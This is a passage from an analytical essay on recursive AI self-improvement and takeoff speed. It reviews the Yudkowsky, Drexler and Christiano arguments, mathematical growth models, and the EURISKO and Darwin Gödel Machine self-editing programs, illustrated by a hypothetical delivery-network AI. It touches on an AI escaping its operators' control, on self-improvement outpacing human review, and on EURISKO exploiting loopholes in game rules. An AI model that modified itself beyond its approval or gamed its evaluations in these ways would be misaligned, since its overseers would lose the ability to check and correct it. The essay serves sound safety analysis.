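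That observation is much less accurate today, because developers often begin with a trained model that someone else has published. Yudkowsky allowed for exceptions among AIs built on the same design, and these have become common.

A managing AI's knowledge can be hard to copy for the simpler reason that it applies to only one network. A rival could steal the entire delivery AI, including what it knows about the northern depot and the faulty rounding rule, and learn little about its own vans. This favours a local lead, especially if the company lets nobody else study its records.

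But the same knowledge is of little use outside the network. The AI will not learn to design computer chips from years of scheduling vans, and it may not learn to design a better AI either. A general method for tracing faults would help much more with self-improvement, but it would also help rivals, since engineers can take it to their next job and a supplier can sell it to everyone. The knowledge that is easiest for the delivery AI to keep from rivals may therefore add the least to its own growth.

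Even if AIs shared their improvements, Yudkowsky expected people to fall behind. Humans would be like a country that no one can invest in and that can't adopt new technology. An AI that thinks thousands of times faster than a person would have little reason to spend what amounts to a year of its own time explaining an idea the person could barely follow. Competition between AI suppliers might keep prices down and stop any one firm from dominating, but it would not help the delivery company's engineers understand the repairs.

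Yudkowsky also doubted that special-purpose AIs could divide the difficult work among themselves. A person who does biology research uses many mental abilities, and an AI with all of them could learn many other jobs. He compared an AI with human-like skill in only one field to a world economy that can manufacture toasters but not light bulbs. On this argument too, the delivery AI could not fully redesign itself while staying special-purpose.

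### Drexler's network of services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that specialised AIs can do this work between them. Developers can automate the tasks of AI research one after another, so that AI speeds up the development of AI even if no single system ever rewrites itself. Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services. It includes the service of developing new services, so the collection can become as flexible as a general mind. An AI agent that pursues its own goals would be one product among many, and progress would not depend on it. He argues that by the time such agents were easy to build, the world would already have the abilities people once expected from them.

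Drexler rejects the idea of a single runaway AI but does not predict a slow takeoff. He calls the automation of research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. He also thinks human oversight need not slow basic research, since people can guide and monitor the work from outside the central loop. The delivery company's engineers, by contrast, are inside the loop, because nothing goes live until they approve it.

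In a version of the delivery scenario built on Drexler's model, the company buys its fault-tracer from one supplier, its code-writer from another and its testing program from a third. The makers of the fault-tracer and the code-writer also use each other's products. Each product may have a k well below one if it works only on itself, while the market as a whole has a k above one. The company can replace any product that goes wrong, which it can't do with a single AI that runs everything. But people could understand every product and still not understand what the products do together, as was already the case with the delivery network long before the company bought any AI.

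Yudkowsky's arguments from 2008 show that Drexler's model needs specialised systems that are good enough at research without becoming general, and that can easily use one another's results. Drexler acknowledges that AI services bring ample risks of their own, including that people could use them to build dangerous agents.

### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for gradual change in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated it in an online chat that began with Yudkowsky's replies to passages from the essay. Christiano's basic claim is that someone will have a very powerful AI before anyone has an incredibly powerful one, and that the weaker AI will already have transformed the world.

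He proposed a test for the claim. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be extremely fast by ordinary standards. Output doubles in about 23 years if it grows 3 per cent a year, and would have to grow about 19 per cent a year to double in four.

Part of his reasoning concerns money. If a group can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, another group could probably have raised half as much six months earlier for an AI that would merely transform it. The earlier group would have had six months of enormous profits, so someone would almost certainly have tried to build that AI.

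Yudkowsky replied that a design with 95 per cent of the right ideas may have far less than 95 per cent of the effect. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their successful aircraft were not slower aircraft that already flew. No one ran a cryptocurrency with a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions a year before Bitcoin. A system with a k of 0.999 also behaves very differently from one with a k of 1.001, even if their designs are very similar.

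Yudkowsky's main example was again chimpanzees. Christiano had argued that chimpanzees are of little practical use because evolution never selected them for usefulness. Developers do try to make AI useful, he reasoned, so if broad ability is valuable, they will build it in early, while it is still weak. Yudkowsky accepted that AI might take a different path from evolution. But he argued that humans prove a fairly small change in design can open up many fields at once, and that Christiano had given no specific reason why AI developers would not find such a change before the economy had had four years to double.

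He also expected world output to be a poor warning sign. Regulation and slow adoption would keep output close to its old trend until an AI was powerful enough to get around them. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference when approval takes most of the time. An AI could therefore improve gradually for years in the laboratory and still fail Christiano's test, because the test measures adoption as well as ability.

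Yudkowsky thought that progress with AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and the language model GPT-3 had been more sudden and more general than Hanson's arguments allowed. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's view had been a poor guide to the years from 2015 to 2020. Human teams built AlphaGo and GPT-3, so neither is evidence about a self-improvement loop. Christiano also expected progress to come more easily where people had previously spent little. The delivery AI's first year could therefore look like a jump, because it would be the first to search through twenty-five years of neglected software, but the easy finds would soon run out.

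Christiano expected AI's contribution to AI research to grow smoothly until people and AI together were twice as productive as before. The next doubling might take another six months, and the one after that three. He asked why AI should overtake human researchers only once it could double its ability in ten seconds, rather than earlier, when doubling still took a year. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress well enough for the question to make sense.

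A company with one AI and one network can measure takeoff speed more easily. The delivery company could apply a smaller version of Christiano's test to its own repair log by checking whether weekly repairs double over some four-month period before they first double within one month. World output would not be a useful measure here, because a single company's AI could escape its operators' control without changing it.

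Christiano conceded that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, for reasons unrelated to what the AI could do, and then one day became willing. The delivery company could cause this by accident. Suppose it forbids the AI to change its own code for five years, while the supplier's updates make it steadily better at repairing everyone else's code. If a new manager then lifts the ban, the AI can immediately start on five years' worth of improvements to itself.

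## Mathematical models of self-improvement

Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano argued about quantities that none of them had measured. Later writers put some of these quantities into equations. The equations show what would have to be true for a hard takeoff to happen, though they can't prove that one will or won't. Researchers can now roughly estimate several of the numbers in them.

### From the multiplier to a growth curve

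The simplest model has one parameter, the improvement multiplier k, which is the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. If k is above 1, the total gain has no limit within the model. If k is below 1, the gains add up to 1/(1 − k) times the first improvement, which is 10 times at k = 0.9 and 100 times at k = 0.99. Someone who estimates k as 0.9 when it is 0.99 will therefore underestimate the total gain tenfold.

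At k = 0.99, an AI needs about 230 rounds to achieve 90% of its total gain. That takes less than ten days if each round lasts an hour and about nineteen years if each lasts a month.

Both k and the length of a round can change as an AI improves, so most models let the speed of improvement depend on how good the AI already is. The standard equation is:

dy/dt = c·y<sup>p</sup>

Here y is the AI's ability, c sets the overall pace, and p describes how strongly current ability helps with further improvement. At p = 1, doubling the AI's ability doubles its rate of improvement. The rate less than doubles if p is lower and more than doubles if p is higher. Each case in the table starts at y = 1, with c = 1 per year.

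| p | Ability after 1 year | After 1.5 years | After 1.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.06 | 3.80 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 4.48 | 6.69 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 16 | 400 |

With p = 1.5, ability becomes infinite at two years. No physical system could reach infinite ability, so the equation must stop holding before then. At c = 1 per century, the same curve takes two hundred years to reach infinity, and people would have generations to respond to most of it.

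### Acceleration without a jump

Even the steepest of these curves is smooth. Ability doubles after 214 days, again after another 151 and again after another 107. Recursion alone therefore accelerates growth but doesn't make it jump. A jump requires something else, such as a threshold in the design, the removal of a bottleneck or a sudden gain in resources.

Suppose the delivery company's AI drafts 100 repairs a week, and its supplier's updates make it 20 per cent faster every month. The engineers can approve only 120 repairs a week, a limit the AI reaches after one month. After two years it can draft about 7,950 a week, but still only 120 go live. The company then replaces the engineers' review with an automatic test, and live repairs jump 66-fold within a week, from 120 to about 7,950, even though the AI is no better than it was the week before. Anyone tracking only live repairs would have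 had no warning, because the two years of steady growth showed up only in the number of drafts.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes the speed of improvement as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the skilled design effort that people and the AI put in, and recalcitrance is the effort a given gain takes. If the AI does all the work, optimisation power is proportional to its ability. With constant recalcitrance, the speed of improvement is then proportional to ability to the power p = 1, so growth is exponential. If recalcitrance is proportional to the square root of ability, p falls to 0.5, and if it is inversely proportional to the square root, p rises to 1.5.

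Bostrom's equation separates disagreements about how much effort an AI will add from disagreements about how hard the remaining problems are, which he calls recalcitrance. The equation gives no forecast by itself, because researchers can estimate recalcitrance only by comparing past effort with past progress.

### Returns to research

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, makes that comparison for AI software. It uses r for the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose the delivery company's fault-tracer takes eight days per fault after 1,000 hours of work on it, four days after 2,000 hours and two days after 4,000. Each doubling of total work has doubled its speed, so r is 1.

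Forethought assumes an AI that can do every task in AI research, running on a fixed stock of computers. In its simplest example, one AI writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers double its efficiency, so the same computers can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, the three doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress keeps slowing. If those two later doublings take only three papers and then four and a half, the times are 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1. If this pattern continues forever, the times add up to eight months, at which point efficiency in the example becomes infinite.

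Research gets harder in both cases. The outcome depends on whether the work needed for a doubling grows faster than the workforce, which doubles each time. In general, each doubling of software needs 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much research as the last one, and twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, so it takes 2<sup>1/r</sup>/2 times as long. This ratio is 1 when r is 1 and lower when r is higher, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. In the growth equation, p equals 2 − 1/r, so the curve with p = 1.5 corresponds to r = 2.

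Growth can still be fast for a while when r is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about thirtyfold in just under a year. If r is 3 instead, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the infinite series of doublings adds up to 81 days.

To estimate r, researchers usually divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, often measured by the number of researchers. Forethought cites central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. It considers the image-recognition estimate, which has a range of 0.8 to 2.4, more relevant than the others. Forethought also calculates an r of 4 for algorithms in general, but puts little trust in that figure. The calculation divides efficiency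 growth of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent in the number of programmers and computer science graduates.

Forethought then raises these estimates because they leave out new capabilities and improvements made after a model's initial training, either of which might double r. Its best guess is about 1 to 4, but it lowers this to about 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware, since past researchers had more and more computers to experiment on. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and if r is 2, it takes 71 per cent as long. The evidence doesn't show whether r is above or below 1. Eventually, r must also fall towards zero as software approaches the best the hardware allows.

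### How long each round takes

In the growth equation, an AI benefits from every improvement instantly, but in practice someone has to build, test and release the improved version first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) models self-improvement as a series of separate rounds and calls the length of a round its "generation time".

If self-improvement happens in separate rounds, ability can become infinite by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before that date. If the first round takes half a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into one year, and even a fixed gain of one point per round is enough. If the rounds instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length grows without limit, so ability stays finite at every date, however large the gain per round. The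 same is true if rounds can never get shorter than some minimum.

Ord concludes that growth faster than exponential usually won't reach infinity in finite time, whereas in the standard equation every curve with p above 1 does. This makes little practical difference to operators, because a system can become just as hard to control while its ability stays finite. For example, an ability score that starts at 2 and is squared once a day has 309 digits after ten days. Ord also warns that speeding up AI research tenfold, even with no further acceleration, would produce a decade of progress each year.

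The path he finds plausible begins with exponential growth at the speed of human research. Growth accelerates as AI takes over more of the work and rounds of improvement get shorter. When rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a faster rate, and finally it levels off near some limit. Shorter rounds speed up growth even if the gain per round stays the same. An AI that improves by 10 per cent a round needs a little over seven rounds to double, which takes about 3.6 years with six-month rounds and 51 days with one-week rounds.

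Ord also shows how hard it is to recognise an explosion while it is happening. If monthly growth rises from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent, growth is clearly accelerating, but those figures also fit a curve that never reaches infinity. Whether growth looks explosive also depends on the scale used. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate when measured by their ratings, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. If the delivery AI's errors become rarer until none are left, the average time between errors goes to infinity, even though the only change is that every parcel is now in the right van.

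He suggests that leading AI companies should have to report their generation times. The delivery company could record its own generation time, from the day the AI finds a weakness in its code to the day the repaired version starts work. If this period keeps shrinking, operators have less time to check each change, whatever shape the curve eventually takes.

### Whether present feedback is strong enough

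In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if human labour and computing power stopped growing. They call this possibility self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps people find better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in the other.

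Their condition is that the product of three numbers is above 1: the return to research, which is essentially Forethought's r; the effect of better algorithms on an AI's capability; and the effect of that capability on research effort. A low value for one can therefore keep the product below 1 even when the other two are high.

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with an index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to this index. With a return of 1, the next doubling needs twice the research effort, so those 4.5 points must double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15 per cent per point.

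The actual gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points above one the company released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers estimate a fourfold speed-up, or about 9 per cent per point, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. On these figures, the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues add that it seems to be getting stronger, so it could meet the condition in the near future.

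This result depends heavily on the return to research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists a published central estimate of 1.89 for language models. Using that value instead of 1 lowers the requirement to about 8 per cent per point, slightly less than the rough estimate of the actual gain. But if the engineers work only twice as fast, rather than four times, the gain falls to about 4 per cent per point, and the loop is too weak with either value. A reliable measurement of the speed-up would therefore help greatly in determining whether the loop is strong enough.

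The condition also concerns only the abilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case where AI improves rapidly at optimising code and solving mathematical problems but slowly at work that is harder to measure. This acceleration could sustain itself without giving an AI the broad abilities that a hard takeoff requires.

### Efficiency and capability

Forethought's r treats research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since it's hard to believe that any number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models at OpenAI.

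Tadepalli models AI research as many interdependent tasks, with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of computers. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. He assumes that ideas get harder to find, so acceleration lasts only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough to make up for it.

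If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. In Tadepalli's baseline model, even with unlimited computing power, an AI that can do half the tasks can raise research output at most about sixfold, and one that can do 90 per cent of them can raise it at most about 370-fold. These limits fall to twofold and tenfold if progress on one task can't make up at all for a lack of progress on another. If only capability improves, the same computers are spread over more tasks but can't do more work in total.

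The return on each side must be above 1. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year while research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli uses tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which measure the length of task an AI can complete in half of its attempts. Length is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and it has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software and estimates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. These figures give capability a return of 3.45.

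Both estimates are very uncertain, with ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges of his inputs, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. He stresses that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover published evidence that is noisy and backward-looking. He has more confidence in the finding that efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of the draws. In his baseline case, lowering that return by about 6 per cent is enough to prevent self-sustaining acceleration.

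The capability estimate measures a task's difficulty by its length. This works poorly for a decision that takes an experienced researcher ten minutes, such as which of two projects to drop. If AI research contains many short tasks like this, the METR trend overstates how quickly AI is taking over the work. The model also never reaches full automation, so it can't describe what happens if AI learns to do every task.

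Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop is now below the threshold, with people still doing much of the research. Tadepalli's baseline, which is just above the threshold, projects where recent trends would eventually lead if they continued. The loop could be too weak today and still become strong enough later.

### Computing power and experiments

The most disputed bottleneck is computing power for experiments, which Tadepalli's model leaves out. Researchers test ideas about AI by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to training that did not directly produce a public product. If the supply of computers stopped growing, millions of AIs doing research might spend most of their time waiting to use them.

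Forethought gives several reasons why research might continue anyway. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments. Small experiments can sometimes replace large ones, as when OpenAI predicted some properties of its model GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also find mistakes before a test begins and stop the test as soon as the result is clear. Some improvements, such as better instructions for a model or better tools around it, need few large experiments.

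Tadepalli cites a study of the 6,930-fold gain in AI training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more at larger scales account for a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 from changes that help equally at any scale. If hardware were fixed, researchers might lose much of the progress assumed in earlier estimates of r.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a possible reply. Researchers may have concentrated on methods for large models because they expected more computers every year, and with a fixed supply they would look for methods that suit it. This is a sensible account of what researchers would try, but it doesn't show that they would find enough such methods.

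Nobody has reliably measured how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. The one attempt that Cunningham and colleagues discuss was inconclusive. They propose giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, though they admit this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

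Training time is a separate bottleneck, because training a new model can take months however quickly AI researchers have ideas. Forethought replies that companies can use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. A 30-fold gain, for instance, could cut training time to a third and leave a tenfold gain for making the model better. If companies kept doing this, training time could approach zero, so Forethought expects this bottleneck to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

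Ord thinks the time needed for a round will probably reach a minimum well above zero. If so, growth can't become infinite, but it can still become extremely fast. If a round shortens from two months to one day, a year contains 365 rounds instead of six.

A company can also use the money its AI earns to buy more computers, so hardware need not stay fixed. This feedback loop is slower than one in software because it requires making chips and building data centres. It also depends on people outside the company. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

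### An AI that manages one system

These estimates describe companies that develop general AI models. The values would differ for an AI that manages a single system, particularly the length of a round, the ease of testing and the ceiling on improvement.

The delivery AI might finish a round within an hour by rewriting its fault-tracer, running the tests and restarting, without training a new model. But when an AI redesigns only the software around an unchanged model, Ord expects the gains to run out quickly, because that software is a small part of what makes the AI good at research. Some evidence would also take longer to collect. The northern depot's half-empty vans appear only on the Tuesday after a public holiday, so the company can't confirm that repair on the road until the next such Tuesday.

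Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. This favours a managing AI at first, because it can test code changes automatically and learn from thousands of attempts. They also show how such an advantage can end in what they call a "growth spurt". Suppose finding a fault and testing the repair on real vans each take half a round. If the AI finds faults twice as fast, the round becomes a third faster. If it finds them a thousand times as fast, the round still becomes only about twice as fast, because the road trials take as long as before.

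Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment with a similar pattern. METR had AI agents speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which progress is easy to measure. The agents found the early improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human experts fell much more slowly.

The system being managed can also set a low ceiling on improvement. If the company's vans burn 20 per cent more fuel than the best possible routes would require, no scheduler can cut fuel use by more than about 17 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues give a similar example from computing, in which code that already gets half the possible performance out of a chip can become at most twice as fast. Growth therefore slows well before it approaches infinity. In a simple version of the model with c = 1 per year, an AI that would improve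 81-fold in 4.4 years without a ceiling improves only ninefold in the same time if the ceiling is ten times its starting level.

The AI's skill at finding faults could keep growing after the network reaches its limit. But as fewer faults remain, the AI has less to practise on and fewer ways to show that a new version of itself is better. The company could raise the network's limit by letting the AI redesign the warehouses and choose new sites for them. This would give the AI more room to improve, but each round would take years because it would include buying land, putting up a building and running it for a season.

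## EURISKO and the Darwin Gödel Machine, two programs that edited their own code

Programs that have edited their own code offer some direct evidence about whether a self-improvement loop speeds up or fades, and two of them are unusually well documented. Douglas Lenat, who later started Cyc, conceived EURISKO in 1976 and developed it into the early 1980s. A group from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI published the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025.

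### Rules stored as data

EURISKO grew out of AM, an earlier Lenat program that looked for new mathematical concepts by making small changes to old ones. AM stored each concept as a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp. Lisp can express a lot of mathematics briefly, so a small change to the code often produced another sensible concept. But as AM built on its own discoveries, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same kinds of change rarely produced anything useful. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown (1984) attributed AM's limit to its failure to discover new heuristics, or rules of thumb, for the fields it opened up.

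Lenat therefore wanted a program that could search for rules the way AM had searched for concepts. Lenat (1983) reports in *EURISKO* that his early attempts went terribly. Each rule had an IF part and a THEN part, many of them blocks of Lisp more than a page long, and a blind change to a block almost always broke it. Over six years he split the blocks into small labelled pieces called slots. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and small changes began to produce useful rules again.

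The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* compares each EURISKO concept to a box of slots. A box could describe a number, a laser gun or a rule. A rule's box had slots for when the rule might apply, what actions it took and who created it. It also had a "worth" from 0 to 1,000 that rose or fell with the rule's usefulness. Because rules had the same format as everything else, a rule that could edit boxes could edit other rules or itself.

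Lenat describes one such change to a rule called H12. H12 had worked well many times, so EURISKO applied another rule, which was to generalise anything with a record like that, and added the job to its task list. When it reached that task, it used a third rule to change the AND joining the conditions in H12's slot for possible relevance to an OR. The same edit to a rule about ships that are slow and unarmoured would make it also cover slow armoured ships and fast unarmoured ones.

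The new version came up for consideration much more often than H12 but applied no more often, so EURISKO deleted it. EURISKO then wrote several rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One banned replacing AND with OR in a rule's conditions, another banned generalising that slot, and a third banned changing the main connective in any slot. Most of these bans were likely to be too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each one only some of the time and recorded how well the ban worked. It eventually kept the first ban and a variant of the second.

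The edit to H12 was a failure, but it left EURISKO slightly better at editing rules. This is a very small closed loop, because a lesson about changing rules affects how the program makes its next change.

### Two fleet contests

Lenat's best-known test of EURISKO was Traveller, a science-fiction war game in which each player designs a fleet with a budget of a trillion credits. The rules filled more than a hundred pages. A ship had about 50 adjustable features and a fleet could contain 100 different ships, so nobody could check every design. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, including weapons and types of damage, and supplied a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships.

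EURISKO then spent 1,300 hours of computer time on simulated battles. After each one, it compared the two fleets, drafted several general rules that would have favoured the winner, and checked them against earlier battles. If more than one rule survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others. At first it changed the ships randomly, but these rules soon guided the changes. One of the most general rules was to choose a design almost as extreme as the game allows.

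The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons. In a typical battle, EURISKO lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost 5, but the opponent had started with only about 20. After four exchanges, the opponent had one ship left and EURISKO had 46. The fleet won the American national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with ships that were mostly fast and had no armour. According to an AI Alignment Forum page by Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg, the organisers then said they would cancel the contest if Lenat entered again, and he agreed to stay away.

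Many of the winning ideas were loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, such as from 370 people to 100. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first hit still left enough crew. Lenat accepted that little of this would help a real navy. He had chosen a field that people had barely explored, and he thought the program's lack of common sense was an advantage there.

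Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the first win and EURISKO about 40. The program came up with all the unusual designs, but Lenat reviewed its results after every twelve hours or so of computing, which would be roughly a hundred times over the 1,300 hours. He removed rules he considered wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. Some of the rules he removed would have wasted a lot of time before EURISKO corrected them. Lenat wrote that neither could have won alone. This is his own estimate, and he did not report running EURISKO without his help to test it.

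EURISKO's other main success was designing three-dimensional computer chips. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, 1982) reports three experiments that produced some new designs and design rules. Here too, people did part of the work. Gibbons, the project's chip expert, decided that EURISKO was working in too much detail and had it design at the level of conduction paths instead.

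### Why EURISKO stalled

Lenat's 1983 paper is optimistic, but it already contains several reasons why the loop stayed weak. In mathematics, EURISKO considered a thousand new concepts in about 500 hours of running and found 200 of them interesting. Eleven of these were valuable new rules and seven were useful new kinds of slot. EURISKO spent about a quarter of its time searching for rules and slots, so each of the eighteen took roughly seven hours. None of the new rules was both powerful and specific to the mathematics it was studying.

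EURISKO did worse at editing its own program code. Lenat had stored the procedure that chose its tasks in the same editable format as its rules, largely so that the program could improve it, but every attempt caused bugs. EURISKO also tried swapping two Lisp functions in its code, a quick test for whether two items are the same object and a slower test for whether they have the same contents. A few swaps improved the code, but most were useless or introduced bugs. Lenat concluded that a large program is so carefully balanced that a random change will probably break it. EURISKO could improve its rules because he had divided them into small pieces of known types, but most of the rest of the program was not in that form.

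Lenat also had to do a lot of preparation by hand for each new field, which Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg consider EURISKO's main limit. The 146 concepts for Traveller fit that explanation, as do the 200 Lisp functions he described for its work on programming. EURISKO could recombine the concepts it had, but it could not read a rulebook and work out new ones for itself. Its progress in a new subject therefore depended on how quickly Lenat could enter them.

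Excitement about this line of work had faded by 1987, when Haase wrote in *Discovery Systems* that AM's apparent promise had not come true and that "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared". The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies on why it first succeeded and then failed. The same criticism largely applies to EURISKO. Lenat was unusually frank about what went wrong, and his explanations are plausible, but he did not test them by removing one part of the program at a time.

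### From proof to testing

EURISKO could not determine in advance whether an edit would help. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a machine that would change itself only after proving that the change was useful. He named it the Gödel machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose 1931 formulas refer to themselves.

According to *2006* (2007), a short history of AI, the software starts with axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its own code and whatever it knows about its surroundings. It also has a utility function, which scores how well things are going. A proof searcher systematically checks possible rewrites, each paired with a possible proof that it will increase utility. When the searcher finds a valid pair, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of its code, including the searcher.

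Schmidhuber argued in *Gödel Machines* that such a machine can't get stuck with a merely decent change, because before it acts it must also prove that it would gain nothing by continuing to look for a better one. This guarantee covers only what the machine can prove from its axioms. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* goes further, claiming that if no provably useful rewrite exists, people won't find one either. That is true of provable improvements, but engineers regularly make useful changes that they can't prove will work.

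*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) states that for most changes to an AI system, proving that the change will help is impossible in practice. Its example is a coding AI that gets an extra tool for running tests. The tool could confuse an AI that works with a different setup, even though it might seem certain to help. The delivery company would have the same difficulty with a new fault-tracer. Proving that it will help would require exact axioms for twenty-five years of undocumented software, the drivers and the weather.

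Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced proof with testing. Their system makes a change, measures the result and records it, much as evolution tries out mutations without checking them beforehand. This makes self-editing practical, but it no longer guarantees that a change is an improvement. A test shows how a new version did on a sample of tasks, and the version may be worse at tasks outside that sample.

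### An archive of agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine begins with one coding agent, a language model plus the software that lets it read, write and run code. The first agent was deliberately simple. It could run commands and view or overwrite whole files. The language model never changes, so the agent edits itself by rewriting the software around the model.

Each round starts with the choice of a parent from an archive of earlier agents. If an agent solves a share *a* of its test tasks and already has *n* children that can still edit code, its weight is:

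weight = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(a − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total for all the agents. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. With nine children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves only 20 per cent. Strong agents therefore become parents more often, but weak ones always have some chance. (The formula leaves out any agent with a perfect score.)

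A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, then reads a record of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement to the agent, written as a request to a software engineer. The parent creates its child by carrying out the request on a copy of its own code. In one early round, an agent replaced its tool for overwriting whole files with one that swaps a specific piece of text. Many later improvements built on that agent.

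Every child first attempts ten tasks, and the system discards any that can no longer edit code. The others join the archive and, in the runs on the SWE-bench benchmark, attempt 50 more tasks. An agent that solves over 40 per cent of these 60 and ranks among the archive's top two gets another 140. Testing in stages saves money, because testing one agent on 60 tasks costs about 350 dollars.

SWE-bench gives an agent a real software project and a description of a fault, then runs hidden tests on its repair. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Polyglot, the other benchmark, mostly involves writing new code in a single file, in any of several programming languages. The best score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on a sample of 50 Polyglot tasks, but on the full benchmark the starting agent scored 14.2 per cent and the best agent only 30.7. The sample overstated the best agent's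 performance, which is a common result of picking the highest of many noisy scores. Zhang and colleagues don't report a similar check on all of SWE-bench, so the 50 per cent figure may be somewhat high as well.

The later agents could view selected lines of a file, make several attempts at a repair and have a model choose the best one. Some of these changes also helped with other language models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, the starting agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5 per cent. On Polyglot, the same two agents scored 35.6 and 36.8 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues take both results as signs that the improvements are general, but the Polyglot gain of about one point is very weak evidence.

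### How much the self-editing added

It matters for a takeoff whether better agents were also better at making improvements. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a version in which the simple first agent did all the editing, so the editor stayed the same even as the agents it produced improved. They also tried a version without an archive, which always built on the newest working agent, and one that always built on the best agent in the archive.

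| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The version with an unchanging editor still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. Self-editing therefore accounts for about a third of the gain on SWE-bench, and for 10 of the 24 points gained on Polyglot. The archive mattered even more, because without it one bad change made every later improvement harder and the system barely progressed. The best agent's lineage includes two agents that scored below their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

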